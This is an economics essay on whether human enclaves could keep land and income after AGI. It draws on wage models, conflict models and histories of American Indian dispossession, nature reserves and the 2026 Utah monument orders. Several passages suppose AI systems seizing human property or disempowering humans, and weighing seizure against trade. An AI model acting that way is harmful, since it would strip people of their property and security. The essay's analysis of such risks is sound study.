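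Whether anyone could live on such a wage depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person, and estimates differ enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and put the hardware to match it at about $15,000 in 2023 prices, or $3,000 a year over five years, before electricity. But Restrepo also cites figures as high as 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would raise the yearly cost a thousandfold, to $3 million. If firms can add computers freely, wages cannot exceed this cost. That limit could be far below subsistence or far above any salary most people have earned, and cheaper chips would lower it.

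Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer, using a thought experiment that resembles a human enclave. Suppose a small group of workers left for a "no-AGI zone" and produced things the old way. They would earn at least their old wages. If the AGI economy paid them less than that in total, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses everything efficiently. So total wages after AGI must be at least as high as before.

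This works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that a no-AGI zone that also needs some other finite resource has to compete with the AGI economy for it. He and Barnett disagree mostly because Barnett's analysis includes land, which can push wages down, and Restrepo's basic model leaves it out. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less sure. They note that rare earth minerals, for example, could still limit growth, and that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also point out that he compares full automation with no automation, so the step from today's partly automated economy could still hurt workers.

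### What follows for an enclave

Restrepo argues in a footnote that even if AGI did nothing to expand the supply of land, the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. Suppose an enclave earns 100 before AGI, 70 from wages and 30 from land. If wages fall to 10, the returns to land must rise to at least 90, because the enclave could always stop trading and live as it did before. Its landowners' income from land would at least triple, while tenants who live only on wages would lose six-sevenths of their income.

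The guarantee holds only if the enclave keeps its land and can return to its old way of life using only what it has. A territory that imports its fuel, medicines and spare parts cannot do that. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests that energy, food and housing may become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour, and the first three are among the things a poor enclave would most need to buy.

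Even secure owners might give up a lot of their land voluntarily. In Song's preliminary model, each person's share of a scarce good such as land is a weighted average of their share of ownership and their share of purchasing power from other sources. With equal weights, an enclave that owns 10% of all land but has almost no other income would use only half its land, or 5% of the total, and lease out the rest. In exchange, it would get about 5% of everything else the economy has to offer, which could be a very good deal.

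An enclave cannot count on wages, so to pay for its upkeep it needs to own assets that outsiders want.

### One hectare of wheat or solar panels

How rich could land make people? One hectare is 10,000 square metres. At the 10 watts per square metre used earlier for a sunny region, it averages 100 kilowatts, or 876 megawatt-hours a year. With round American prices, the comparison with wheat looks like this:

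| | Solar panels | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 876 megawatt-hours | 3.5 tonnes |
| Assumed price | $50 per megawatt-hour | $200 per tonne |
| Gross revenue | $43,800 | $700 |

The panels bring in more than 60 times as much, but most of that pays for equipment. The hectare needs about 500 kilowatts of panels, which cost $400,000 at 80 cents per watt installed, or about $32,000 a year over 30 years at 7% interest. Maintenance and insurance might take another $8,000. That leaves about $3,600 a year for the land and any profit. If the panels cost $1 per watt, the project would lose about $4,500 a year and nobody would build it.

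Actual leases are consistent with this. Solar developers in the United States typically pay roughly $1,200 to $5,000 a hectare per year, while average cropland rents for about $400. Solar therefore pays the landowner perhaps 3 to 12 times what farming does, which is a big difference to a farmer but far less than a factor of 60.

Solar pays much better than farming, but most farmland is still farmland, mainly because the world needs very little of it for electricity. Generating all the electricity people use today would take about 370,000 square kilometres of solar farms at this power density, an area equal to between 2% and 3% of the world's cropland. Developers want the few fields near a substation with spare capacity, and they can also build on desert and pasture. Solar farms in a region all produce most at midday, so each new one lowers the price that all of them get. If conversion did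 cut into the harvest, wheat would become more expensive and farmers would have more reason to keep growing it.

That last protection depends on people having money to buy bread. If Barnett is right about wages, and nothing replaces them, hungry people might not be able to outbid a data centre even when food is short.

At today's lease rates, an enclave would earn little from its land. The million people in the earlier example had 0.2 hectares of cropland each. If they leased all of it at $5,000 a hectare, each person would receive $1,000 a year, and they would have to import their food. An income of $10,000 each would require a rent of $50,000 a hectare, which is more than the gross revenue from the electricity. Rents could get that high only if electricity sold for far more than it costs to generate, and as long as other sunny land is available, competitors will build on it and bring the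 price down. Goods could also become so cheap that $1,000 buys a comfortable life. Otherwise, ordinary land will make its owners rich only after the good sites elsewhere have run out, and by then outsiders would want it much more.

### Whether ownership would last

All of this assumes that the owners keep their property. People who think they would often point to retirees, who do no work but still live on savings and pensions that younger, stronger people could easily take. Every individual is weak compared with the rest of society, yet the law protects most of us. AI systems might keep similar laws for their own reasons, since an AI that helps rob humans today has to worry about being robbed later.

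*AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a legal version of this case. It uses game theory to argue that humans and AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though conflict leaves both worse off. Letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages would give both sides something to gain from peaceful trade. When a reader asked online whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything, one of the authors replied that a key question is whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. A comparative advantage may not help workers much because, as Barnett points out, it can pay almost nothing. Landowners are in a better position because they have something to trade besides their labour.

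The retiree analogy is weaker than it looks, because retired people vote, their children care about them, and most workers expect to retire one day. None of this may be true of humans among AIs. The argument from precedent is stronger, but it depends on AIs believing that a rule against human owners could later apply to them. If the rule singled out biological humans, AIs would have little to fear from it. Even if AIs would profit as a group from seizing human property, they might not do it. They would have to agree on how to divide it, and many of them might do business with human owners.

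Humans could also lose their land to a land tax, without anyone abolishing property. Suppose a farmer's hectare earns $400 a year as a farm but could earn $3,000 as a solar site. At a 5% return, it would sell for about $60,000. An ordinary property tax of 1% of market value would then be $600 a year, more than the land earns as a farm. A tax of 80% of the land's rental value, closer to what followers of the economist Henry George have in mind, would be $2,400.

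This farmer could afford the tax by leasing out the hectare. He would pay the $600 and keep $2,400, six times what the land earned before. But he would have to stop farming it, and if his house stood there he would have to move. An owner who refused to lease would run up debts until he had to sell. An enclave that sets its own taxes, or is exempt from outside ones, avoids this problem. Elsewhere, governments can tax farmland on its value for farming, as many American states do, but the legislature can end that protection.

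Differences in growth rates also compound. Suppose humans and AI systems each start with half of all wealth, and that human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%. Humans would hold about 20% of the total after 30 years and about 1% after a century, though their wealth would still have more than quadrupled in the first 30 years. People could avoid falling behind by buying shares in the same fast-growing companies, if those companies sell shares to them and the owners do not spend too much of the returns.

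Slow compounding hurts people who have to buy land, but it does not by itself take land from owners who never sell. If land prices rise with total wealth, the plot that a family with savings but no land can afford shrinks every year. An enclave that already has enough land for its people is safe from this unless its population grows, it borrows against the land, or it has to sell some to pay for imports.

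### Politics and force

In these wage models, the only way to get land or labour is to pay for it. Restrepo assumes that workers and owners of compute receive what they add to output, and his proof that people as a group gain depends on that assumption. Thompson and colleagues object that extreme inequality could give the owners of AI companies overwhelming political power, and that these owners might then change who gets paid. In that case, the enclave that should have earned 90 from its land might earn only 10, because a new law capped its rents or transferred the difference to somebody else.

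The models also have no term for the cost of taking something by force, so in them higher rents always benefit the landowner. In the worked example, rent rose about 500-fold. This multiplies what each hectare is worth to its owner, if the title holds, and to anyone able to seize it. The models can't be used to work out when seizing land becomes cheaper than renting it.

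## Conflict models on whether holding little of value keeps an enclave safe

Unlike the wage models, conflict models allow a stronger party to take an asset without paying its owner. The stronger party compares the asset's value to it, the price the owner would accept and the resources needed to seize it. Having little of value helps an enclave only by changing that comparison.

### Raid or trade

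In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain why white Americans mostly bought land from American Indians in some periods and mostly fought for it in others. They assumed that each side chose to fight or bargain depending on which it thought would leave it better off. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* makes the same assumption about warfare between tribes.

The legal scholar Kades explains the reasoning behind this kind of model in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000). War destroys lives, labour and property that neither side recovers. If both sides foresee the same result, they can agree in advance on something close to it and share what the war would have destroyed, so war should not occur. The stronger side gets better terms because neither will accept less than it could get by fighting. On this view, wars happen when one side overrates its chances or when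 the two cannot easily make a deal.

The model therefore predicts that a stronger party will buy when fighting would bring heavy losses and bargaining is easy, and will seize more often if fighting becomes less damaging or bargaining becomes harder. Early American leaders made the same calculation. In King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's adult men died and more than half its towns were damaged or destroyed. George Washington told Congress in 1783 that buying Indian land would cost less than a war. Congress later called payment the "substitute which humanity and expediency have imposed, in place of the sword".

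Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney, who wrote that treaties between the U.S. government and Indian tribes far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also headed *Raid or Trade?*, dates the shift from treaties to battles to about 1830. Congress voted in 1871 to ratify no more Indian treaties.

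*Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, summarises Anderson and McChesney's two main explanations. The first is that as the frontier moved west, settlers met nomadic tribes whose land rights were less clear, so it was harder to know whom to pay. The second is that the United States acquired a standing army. Settlers who wanted Indian land had previously had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Now they could call on soldiers whom all taxpayers paid for, so they bore little of the burden of war, though war may have been as wasteful as ever for the country.

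Historians dispute parts of this account. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* cites the change from militia to army to argue that government caused most of the violence in the West, and History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) rejects that argument outright. Kades accepts that the United States took little land by direct force but calls the choice between raid and trade a false dichotomy, because many purchases involved bluffs, fraud and threats. An enclave may likewise lose nearly everything through treaties and payments that look peaceful on record.

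### A simplified version with three numbers

A simplified version, which uses invented numbers and is not Anderson and McChesney's own model, shows how these outcomes depend on one another. V is what an asset is worth to an outsider beyond its next best alternative, U is what it is worth to the holder, and C is the cost of taking it. Both sides know all three numbers, any attempt to take the asset succeeds, and the outsider cares only about what it gains and spends.

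| V (outsider) | U (holder) | C (cost of taking) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 | Left alone |
| 10 | 4 | 12 | Sale at a price between 4 and 10 |
| 50 | 4 | 12 | Sale at no more than 12 |
| 50 | 4 | 2 | Taking |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Taking |

Suppose the asset is a dry pasture with plenty of similar land nearby, and it is worth 3 to the outsider (V = 3). The owners want 4 for it and seizing it would cost 12, so the outsider leaves them alone.

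Then somebody builds a power line past the pasture, and V rises to 10. Seizing the land would still lose the outsider 2, so the outsider has to offer a price the owners will accept. If several outsiders want the land, they may bid the price up towards 10. A single buyer can hold out for a price near 4. Kades argues that American law created a single buyer on purpose. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the United States could acquire Indian land, which stopped settlers from bidding against one another. An enclave whose treaty let it sell to only one power would also have no competing bids to raise its price.

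At V = 50, the outsider could seize the pasture for 12 and come out 38 ahead, so it has no reason to pay the owners more than 12. With secure title, they might have got close to 50. The deal still looks like a sale and leaves them better off than keeping the land in peace would have, but the threat has cost them up to 38. Even 4 is not a firm minimum, because owners who expect to lose everything by refusing might accept 3. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied treaties with American Indians and concluded that the government used its military superiority to push down the price of land.

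If C falls to 2, the outsider will pay at most 2, but the owners would not freely sell for less than 4. They can refuse and lose the land, or sign it away under threat for almost nothing. Either way the land is taken, because the owners have not freely consented.

The last row matters most for a poor enclave. The pasture is worth only 3 to the outsider, less than it is worth to its owners, but the outsider still takes it because doing so costs 2. The outsider gains 1 and the owners lose 4. This enclave was safe at C = 12, and a fall in C is enough to make it unsafe even if the enclave itself doesn't change.

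So low value protects an enclave only while it stays below the cost of taking the land, and technology can change both the value (V) and the cost (C). Suppose C starts at 12 and halves every decade. After three decades it is 1.5, and an outsider would seize even the pasture worth 3. If the pasture's value also doubles every decade, then after two decades V is 12 and C is 3, and the owners lose the land ten years sooner. An AI-driven economy could plausibly lower C a long way, since machines could do the fighting, surveillance and legal work without risking many lives. But machines can also defend, and if they make defence cheaper than attack, C could rise.

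### How outsiders can lower the cost in advance

C is not a fixed fact about a territory. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, respond to Anderson and McChesney with a game in which the stronger side can use violence before it makes an offer:

1. Settlers arrive and choose a level of violence, which includes threats and disrupting the food supply.
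2. The Indigenous people choose how much to resist, which makes the violence more expensive for the settlers.
3. The settlers offer compensation for the land.
4. The Indigenous people accept or refuse. If they refuse, there is a war, which the settlers win with some probability.

In this game, the settlers use violence early because it lets them pay less later, and they can do this without a war ever breaking out. Kades describes the same thing happening on the frontier, where settlement spread disease and reduced the number of animals that tribes could hunt, which weakened the tribes before negotiations began. An outsider that controlled an enclave's electricity supply could similarly let the supply become unreliable for a few years and then make an offer.

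The game also accounts for how much the Indigenous people depend on the settler economy. Greater dependence makes them value compensation more, so it becomes more profitable for the settlers to make an offer the Indigenous people will accept and less profitable to seize the land. An enclave that imports most of what it needs might therefore face a lower risk of invasion and a higher risk of selling cheaply.

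### Whether a rich enclave could protect itself

The opposing view is that valuable assets make an enclave safer, because the enclave can spend the income on defence, lawyers and allies. Companies that lease land from the enclave may also help to protect it, since they have a reason to object if somebody else tries to seize the land.

The model in *Trade and Security, I* (Anderson and Marcouiller, 1997) gives this some theoretical support. In it, people choose between producing goods and preying on those who do. In one possible outcome, nobody trades, so there is no predation and no need for defence. This resembles the position of a poor and isolated enclave. In another, people trade and defend themselves so well that predation stops. Two-thirds of the outcomes with trade are secure in this way, but trade of any kind survives only within a narrow range of security conditions.

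Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that when allied activists make resistance easier, the Indigenous people resist more, the settlers use less violence and the compensation rises. Their example is the American veterans who joined the protest against the Dakota Access Pipeline at Standing Rock. Poor communities can have such allies too, though money probably makes them easier to keep.

However, a rich enclave needs far more protection than a poor one. To be safe from seizure, the enclave with V = 3 has to raise C from 2 to just above 3, while the enclave with V = 50 has to raise it to just above 50. If each unit of spending adds 3 to C, the poor enclave spends about a third of a unit, and the rich one spends about 16 and keeps most of its wealth. If each unit adds only half a unit to C, the poor enclave spends about 2, half of what its land is worth to it, but the rich one would have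 to spend about 96, more than its asset is worth to anyone.

The argument for wealth is therefore strongest when protection has a large fixed cost. If a competent legal team or a working air-defence system costs at least 5, only the rich enclave can afford it. Such fixed costs seem realistic for both courts and armies.

Wealth also attracts more outsiders. An enclave has to deter all of them, including the strongest and most reckless, and one outsider may seize an asset mainly to keep it from another. Rivals can instead bid up the asset's price or protect the enclave from each other, but the enclave cannot choose how they respond. Allies may also lose, as Bolivia and Peru did when they fought Chile under a defensive alliance from 1879 to 1884 over deposits of guano, used as fertiliser.

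Wealth can also corrupt an enclave's leaders. Kades records that American officials bribed chiefs to agree to sales, and that Andrew Jackson thought the bribes had to stay secret or the chiefs would lose their influence. Suppose an asset is worth 50 to an outsider and would cost 12 to take by force. If one leader can sign it away and would do so for a bribe of 3, the outsider can get it for 3, and spending more on the army would not raise that cost. The enclave could require a public vote on every sale, so that an outsider would have to bribe many people instead of one.

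In theory, poverty helps an enclave because it needs less protection and its leaders have less to sell. But a poor enclave also has little to spend if its holdings become easier to take.

### Why growing scarcity can lead to war

The example above compares fixed numbers, but the value of a resource can rise while its owners are using it up. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) models a country that owns an exhaustible resource and a stronger country that buys it. In each period, the buyer decides how heavily to arm and whether to invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest.

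The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If a 10% price rise makes them buy 5% less, the elasticity is about 0.5. Demand with an elasticity below 1 is inelastic, meaning that when a resource becomes scarcer, its price rises enough to increase total spending on it. For oil, Acemoglu and colleagues cite short-run estimates of 0.01 to 0.1, and long-run estimates that are higher but still below 1.

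By seizing the resource, the buyer avoids having to pay for it. In the simplest version of the model, a fixed amount of arms is enough to capture the whole stock, and the gain from war over permanent peace is:

gain from war = k × S^(1 − 1/σ) − cost of arms

Here S is the remaining stock, σ is the elasticity of demand and k is a constant. Suppose the payments the buyer avoids are worth 8 when the stock is full, and the arms cost 20.

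| Remaining stock | Payments avoided if σ = 0.5 | Payments avoided if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 8 |
| Half | 16 | 5.7 |
| Quarter | 32 | 4 |

If demand for the resource is inelastic, war is not worthwhile at first but becomes so by the time three-quarters of the stock has been used up. War becomes less worthwhile as the stock shrinks if demand is elastic.

In the competitive version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, many small firms own the resource, and each takes the price as given. If they expect an invasion, they sell as much as they can before it comes. That makes the remaining stock scarcer and brings the invasion forward, which they call the "unraveling of peace". If nothing limits how fast firms can extract the resource, any war happens at the beginning.

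With inelastic demand, making the war more expensive does not prevent it in this version, because the payments the buyer could avoid eventually exceed any fixed cost. But if fighting would destroy enough of the resource that even a heavily armed invader could capture only a small share, there is permanent peace. An enclave might therefore be safer with assets that would not survive a fight, such as delicate equipment that only its own people can run, than with ore that an invader could dig up afterwards.

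A government that controls the resource can sometimes keep the peace by extracting it more slowly and offering the buyer better terms. If war would be ruinous enough for the owner, this always works. But neither country can bind itself to future behaviour, so the buyer has to stay armed in every period to keep getting good terms, and the owner indirectly pays for those arms. If they cost too much, the owner may prefer a single war to paying for them indefinitely, and make an offer so poor that the buyer invades. This can happen even in some cases where there would have been peace if competing firms had controlled the resource. An enclave that paid a stronger neighbour to leave it alone would have a similar problem, because the neighbour could ask for more the next year.

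This model applies most directly to a mineral with few substitutes, such as gallium. Land is not used up, but it can become scarce in much the same way once growing demand has filled the other good sites. The model also assumes that the owners have no use for the resource themselves, but people live on an enclave's land and would presumably be much less willing to sell it.

Two of the wars that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss count against the idea that poverty keeps an enclave safe. Chile went to war after agricultural demand had raised the value of the guano deposits. In the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935, Paraguay fought Bolivia for a region that people wrongly believed to contain a lot of oil. V is only what the outsider believes an asset to be worth, so an outsider can attack an enclave for something it does not have.

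### Where the models may fail for AI systems

These models were made for human governments and settlers, whose aims are fairly easy to guess. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that both governments want to maximise their citizens' consumption. An AI system might want an enclave's land for a reason nobody there had thought of, or might want the enclave to continue existing. In either case, the inhabitants could not estimate V from market prices. Errors in estimating such values are also dangerous, because an enclave that believes C is 40 when it is really 12 may refuse any offer below 30 and lose everything.

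AI systems might also plan over much longer periods than people do. Suppose an asset yields 0.5 a year forever and costs 12 to seize. To an outsider that discounts the future at 5% a year, the asset is worth 10, so seizing it would be a mistake. At a discount rate of 0.5%, it is worth 100. A single war or lawsuit would hardly deter an outsider that patient, but a lasting penalty might. If the seizure also cost the outsider 0.6 a year in lost trade, that loss would be worth 120, more than the asset itself, and the outsider would do better to leave the enclave alone. A patient outsider might also wait until the cost of seizure had fallen.

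Legal or moral constraints built into an AI system could change the result. If the system would never take property without consent, C is effectively infinite, and the enclave with V = 50 and otherwise C = 2 could sell for anything between 4 and 50. A narrower constraint might rule out theft but allow compulsory purchase under a valid law, in which case the enclave's safety would depend on that law.

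A reliable constraint would also remove one cause of war in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where peace breaks down partly because the stronger country cannot promise never to invade. If an enclave could verify that an AI system was unable to break such a promise, it could trust the system more than it could trust most governments. But anyone who can retrain the system could remove the constraint, so an enclave would need to know how difficult or expensive that would be.

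## Historical data on whether poor land was left alone

If the conflict models are right, outsiders should have left land alone wherever they would have lost more by taking it than it was worth to them. A present-day map seems to support this. Many American Indian reservations are dry or remote, and many national parks are in mountains that nobody wanted to farm.

But a map of what people still hold leaves out everyone who lost all their land, so it fits two histories. In one, outsiders passed over poor land and its holders kept it. In the other, outsiders took nearly everything, including poor land, and later set aside the parts they wanted least for the original holders. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted is called survivorship bias. The table uses invented numbers to show how it could arise with 100 communities on good land and 100 on poor land.

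| | Poor land spared | Poor land left over |
|---|---|---|
| Communities on poor land that keep it | 80 | 0 |
| Communities on good land that keep it | 5 | 0 |
| Communities that outsiders move onto poor land | 0 | 80 |
| Communities that outsiders move onto good land | 0 | 5 |
| Share of remaining territories that are poor | 94% | 94% |

An enclave would want to know the chance that a community on poor land keeps its home. That chance is 80% in one history and zero in the other, even though the two maps look the same at the end.

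### Farmland and allotment on reservations

Between 1887 and 1934, the US government divided much of the land on American Indian reservations into private plots, a policy called allotment. A family typically received a plot that the government held in trust for 25 years, after which the family could get full title and sell it. The government sold much of the remaining land to settlers. By the usual estimate, Indian landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million over the period.

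Allotment avoids part of the survivorship problem because most of the reservations already existed when it began. Researchers can start with a list of territories and see which ones the government later allotted. Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2020), in *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty*, found that the government promoted private titles where the land was good. So the reservations with the poorest soil were relatively safe from allotment, as the conflict models predict.

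Poor land also did not always leave people worse off later. In an earlier version of the research, Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2018) compared each reservation's share of prime farmland with its American Indian residents' income per person from 1970 to 2010. Across ordinary US counties, more prime land goes with higher income. Across reservations, the relationship is U-shaped, with the lowest incomes at middling shares of prime land, and the U has become more pronounced over time.

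Their explanation is that the government often began allotment on mid-quality reservations without completing it. A plot that stayed in trust passed to the owner's heirs jointly. If every owner of a 160-acre plot leaves an equal share to each of four children, after three generations the plot has 64 owners, each with the equivalent of 2.5 acres. Anyone who wants to build on the plot or lease it may need many of the owners to agree, and federal officials have to administer the arrangement. Once Leonard and colleagues controlled for this splitting of ownership, more prime land was associated with higher income on reservations too.

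An enclave with moderately valuable land could therefore end up worse off than one with poor land. Outsiders might want the land enough to break up the community's joint ownership, but not enough to replace it with an arrangement that works better.

However, income is an imperfect measure of safety. Clear private title makes land easy to sell, and on many reservations with good soil much of the land passed to settlers, so residents could have fairly high incomes while holding only a small part of what they once owned. The reservations also differed in other ways, such as distance from a railway, and officials may have responded to those differences. Because the comparison starts with existing reservations, it can't show how tribes came to live on them.

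### What tribes hold now compared with what they lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Farrell, Burow and McConnell, 2021) compares tribes' historical territories with the land they hold today. The sample covers 380 tribes, with records from the 1500s through the 19th century, according to EcoWatch's *Dispossession, Forced Relocation Left Indigenous People to Suffer Ravages of Climate Crisis*.

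The tribes lost about 99% of their land in what is now the contiguous United States. EcoWatch gives 98.9%, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond ‘Trail of Tears’* gives 98.8%. The tribes that still exist hold an average of 2.6% of their former area. The 99% calculation counts land used by several tribes once for each tribe, which raises the total. The 56.2 million acres that the federal government holds in trust equal about 3% of the contiguous United States, so if tribes once held essentially all of it, counting each acre once would give a loss of about 97%.

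Farrell and colleagues also found that the land tribes have now is hotter and drier on average than the land they had before, and less likely to lie over valuable oil and gas. The Monitor reports that tribes lost land suitable for agriculture as well.

Poor land is overrepresented in what tribes hold today, but this does not show that outsiders spared it. The US government and settlers forced Native peoples an average of 150 miles from their original territories. If a tribe moved that far now has dry land, others chose that land for it, probably because few settlers wanted it at the time. Farrell and colleagues also think that gaps in the historical record lead them to underestimate how much land tribes once had.

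### Where governments put nature reserves

Nature reserves are the largest set of places that governments have promised to leave undeveloped, and researchers can compare them across most of the world. A reserve differs from a human enclave because often nobody lives there and the government that protects it also controls it.

In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) compared protected land with the rest of the country in each of 147 countries, looking at elevation, slope, distance to roads and cities, and suitability for farming. In a large majority of countries, the reserves were on higher, steeper ground and further from roads and cities. Within a country, this bias tended to be stronger for the more strictly protected reserves. In *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017) asked whether governments had aimed for a balanced sample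 of environments, picked places with special qualities, or protected whatever land was easiest to protect. They concluded that the last of these, opportunity, explains the global pattern.

So governments readily promise to protect land that few people want. This is only weak evidence that low value makes them more likely to keep the promise, because a survey of existing reserves leaves out any that governments had already abolished. Joppa and Pfaff also did not include minerals among the land characteristics they tested, and a steep, remote mountain may have copper under it.

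A second study, *Global protected area impacts* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2010), came closer to testing whether unwanted land is safe. It estimated how much protection reduces the clearing of forest and other natural land cover. Comparing reserves with all other land would exaggerate the benefit, because reserves tend to be on remote land, which people would have cleared less anyway. Joppa and Pfaff therefore matched protected land with similar unprotected land.

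Suppose people clear 2% of the land inside reserves, 12% of all land outside, and 5% of the unprotected land that is as steep and remote as the reserves. Protection then prevents 3 percentage points of clearing, rather than the 10 points found by comparing reserves with all outside land. Location accounts for the other 7 points.

Joppa and Pfaff found that protection reduced clearing in 75% of the countries. In about 80% of the countries, however, matching protected land with similar unprotected land cut the estimated benefit by half or more. This is some of the best evidence that people leave unattractive land alone even without a legal barrier. But it concerns the clearing of forests and grasslands rather than their ownership, and a company can buy or seize a forest long before anybody clears it.

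### How often governments remove protection

Governments can loosen a reserve's rules, shrink it or abolish it. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,749 such legal changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. The changes removed 519,857 square kilometres from protection, an area about the size of Spain, and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million. The United States accounted for 269 of the changes, and the Amazonian countries for 440.

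Of the changes, 62% were associated with industrial-scale resource extraction and development. Another 28% involved land claims and local resource use, and some of these may have returned land to people with a better claim to it than the government had.

Reserves covered about an eighth of the Earth's land surface, or roughly 18 million square kilometres, when Joppa and Pfaff published their first study. The area removed equals about 3% of that, and the area with looser rules about 9%. These ratios are rough because the two datasets cover different years and governments have since restored some of what they removed. But most reserves seem to have kept their boundaries so far.

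Golden Kroner and colleagues also found that 78% of the changes occurred since 2000. This could be because governments have become more willing to break old promises, because there are more reserves to change, or because recent laws are easier to find.

The count is weak evidence of whether valuable reserves are at greater risk, because it leaves out the reserves that governments didn't shrink. Suppose governments shrink 62 reserves for mining and 38 for other reasons. If 5,000 reserves contain minerals that companies want, the risk from mining is about 1%. If only 100 do, it is 62%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know the value of all the reserves that governments left alone.

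### Minerals that became valuable later

Settlers judged land mainly by its soil, rain and access to markets. They had little reason to look for lithium, cobalt or rare earths, which hardly anybody used at the time. A boundary drawn around poor farmland could therefore enclose a valuable mineral deposit by accident.

The broadest evidence for such revaluation comes from mines that supply minerals for batteries, grids, wind turbines and solar panels. *Energy transition minerals and their intersection with land-connected peoples*, by Owen, Kemp and colleagues, maps 5,097 mining projects for about 30 minerals, both existing and possible future ones, and compares their locations with maps of Indigenous land and with measures of farming, water risk and conflict. *54% of projects extracting clean energy minerals overlap with Indigenous lands*, a summary of the work by Kemp, Owen and Muir (2022),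 reports that 54% of the projects are on or near Indigenous peoples' lands.

"On or near" is a loose category. *Challenges and opportunities of mineral extraction for energy transition on Indigenous land* gives a narrower figure of 29%, for projects on land that Indigenous peoples are recognised as managing or having some control over. Indigenous peoples manage or have rights over roughly a quarter of the world's land, according to a widely used estimate, so 29% is only slightly more than you would expect if companies chose sites at random.

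That is still a striking result for land that outsiders are supposed to have left alone because it was worthless. Indigenous peoples seem to have ended up with land that was poor in what people wanted when the boundaries were drawn, rather than poor in everything. Perhaps mining companies had also already mined more of the easy deposits elsewhere.

The projects may not all be takings, because a community may own the mine, lease the land to a company or stop the project, and some projects may never open. To measure the risk from revaluation, researchers would have to follow the same territories over time and compare those where a mineral's price rose with similar ones where it did not.

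### The 2026 monument orders

Two orders from July 2026 show how a revaluation of land can become part of the case for removing its protection. They concern Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante, two national monuments in southern Utah. A national monument is federal land that a president has protected under the Antiquities Act of 1906, so neither monument was tribal property. But several tribes regard the land as sacred, and a commission of tribal representatives had helped manage Bears Ears.

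Both monuments have changed size repeatedly.

| Year | President | Bears Ears (acres) | Grand Staircase-Escalante (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | Not yet a monument | 1.7 million |
| 2016 | Obama | 1.35 million | 1.87 million |
| 2017 | Trump | About 0.2 million | About 1 million |
| 2021 | Biden | 1.36 million | 1.87 million |
| 2026 | Trump | 121,096 | 181,541 |

Trump's order on Bears Ears, *Modifying the Bears Ears National Monument* (White House, 2026), gives mostly legal reasons. The Antiquities Act limits a monument to the smallest area compatible with proper care of the protected objects, and he argues that many of the canyons, mesas and rock carvings are too common to qualify. He also cites the limited budgets of the agencies that manage the land.

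But he also makes an economic argument. The region contains silver, copper, molybdenum, lead, uranium, vanadium and zinc, and he says that some of the land "can and should be put to a higher-priority use". He says the need to rely less on foreign minerals is "greater than it was in 2017", and gives this as a reason to remove land he left in the monument that year. The White House's *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument* (2026) repeats the argument with a longer list of minerals.

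The orders opened the excluded land to new mining claims after 60 days, subject to existing restrictions. Trump also ended the tribal commission. Five tribes will each have one of the 15 seats on a separate advisory committee for Bears Ears. Local governments will have four seats, and Utah's governor will recommend members for the other six.

Together the orders removed about 2.9 million acres, or 11,900 square kilometres. That is more than 2% of the total area that governments worldwide removed in 126 years, as estimated by Golden Kroner and colleagues. The excluded land keeps some protection. More than 800,000 acres of Grand Staircase-Escalante and about 381,000 acres of Bears Ears were already wilderness study areas, which federal law requires the government to keep fit for designation as wilderness. The Utah House of Representatives likewise says in *The State of Utah Applauds National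 Monuments Modifications* (2026) that the excluded land remains protected as public land under other laws.

AI plays a modest part in this. In 2018, after the previous reduction, a local company dug up 30 tons of ore at Bears Ears in search of uranium, then stopped because prices were too low. Mother Jones' *When Trump opened up Bears Ears, the hobbyists swooped in* (2026) reports that state and federal officials now promote nuclear power partly to supply the electricity AI is expected to need. The country's last conventional uranium mill is also right beside the old monument boundary, so miners would not have to haul ore far.

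On 11 September, the first day the land was open, miners filed 16 claims at Bears Ears, all apparently small-scale and local. Thirteen came from the company that had stopped digging in 2018. *Tribes Call Trump Monument Cuts A Risk To Sacred Utah Land* (Owens, 2026) reports that, according to the tribes' court filings, there were nearly 200 new claims across the two monuments by November.

A claim costs little to file and does not show that anybody has found profitable ore. Steve Bloch, a lawyer for the Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance, doubts that there is enough uranium to justify mining, since people had searched the area for decades without establishing a production-level mine. An energy industry group also said that Bears Ears had never been a significant prospect for oil and gas, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Slashes Bears Ears, Grand Staircase by 90% to Open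 3M Acres* (2026). Outsiders may be seeking resources that the land does not have, as in the Chaco War.

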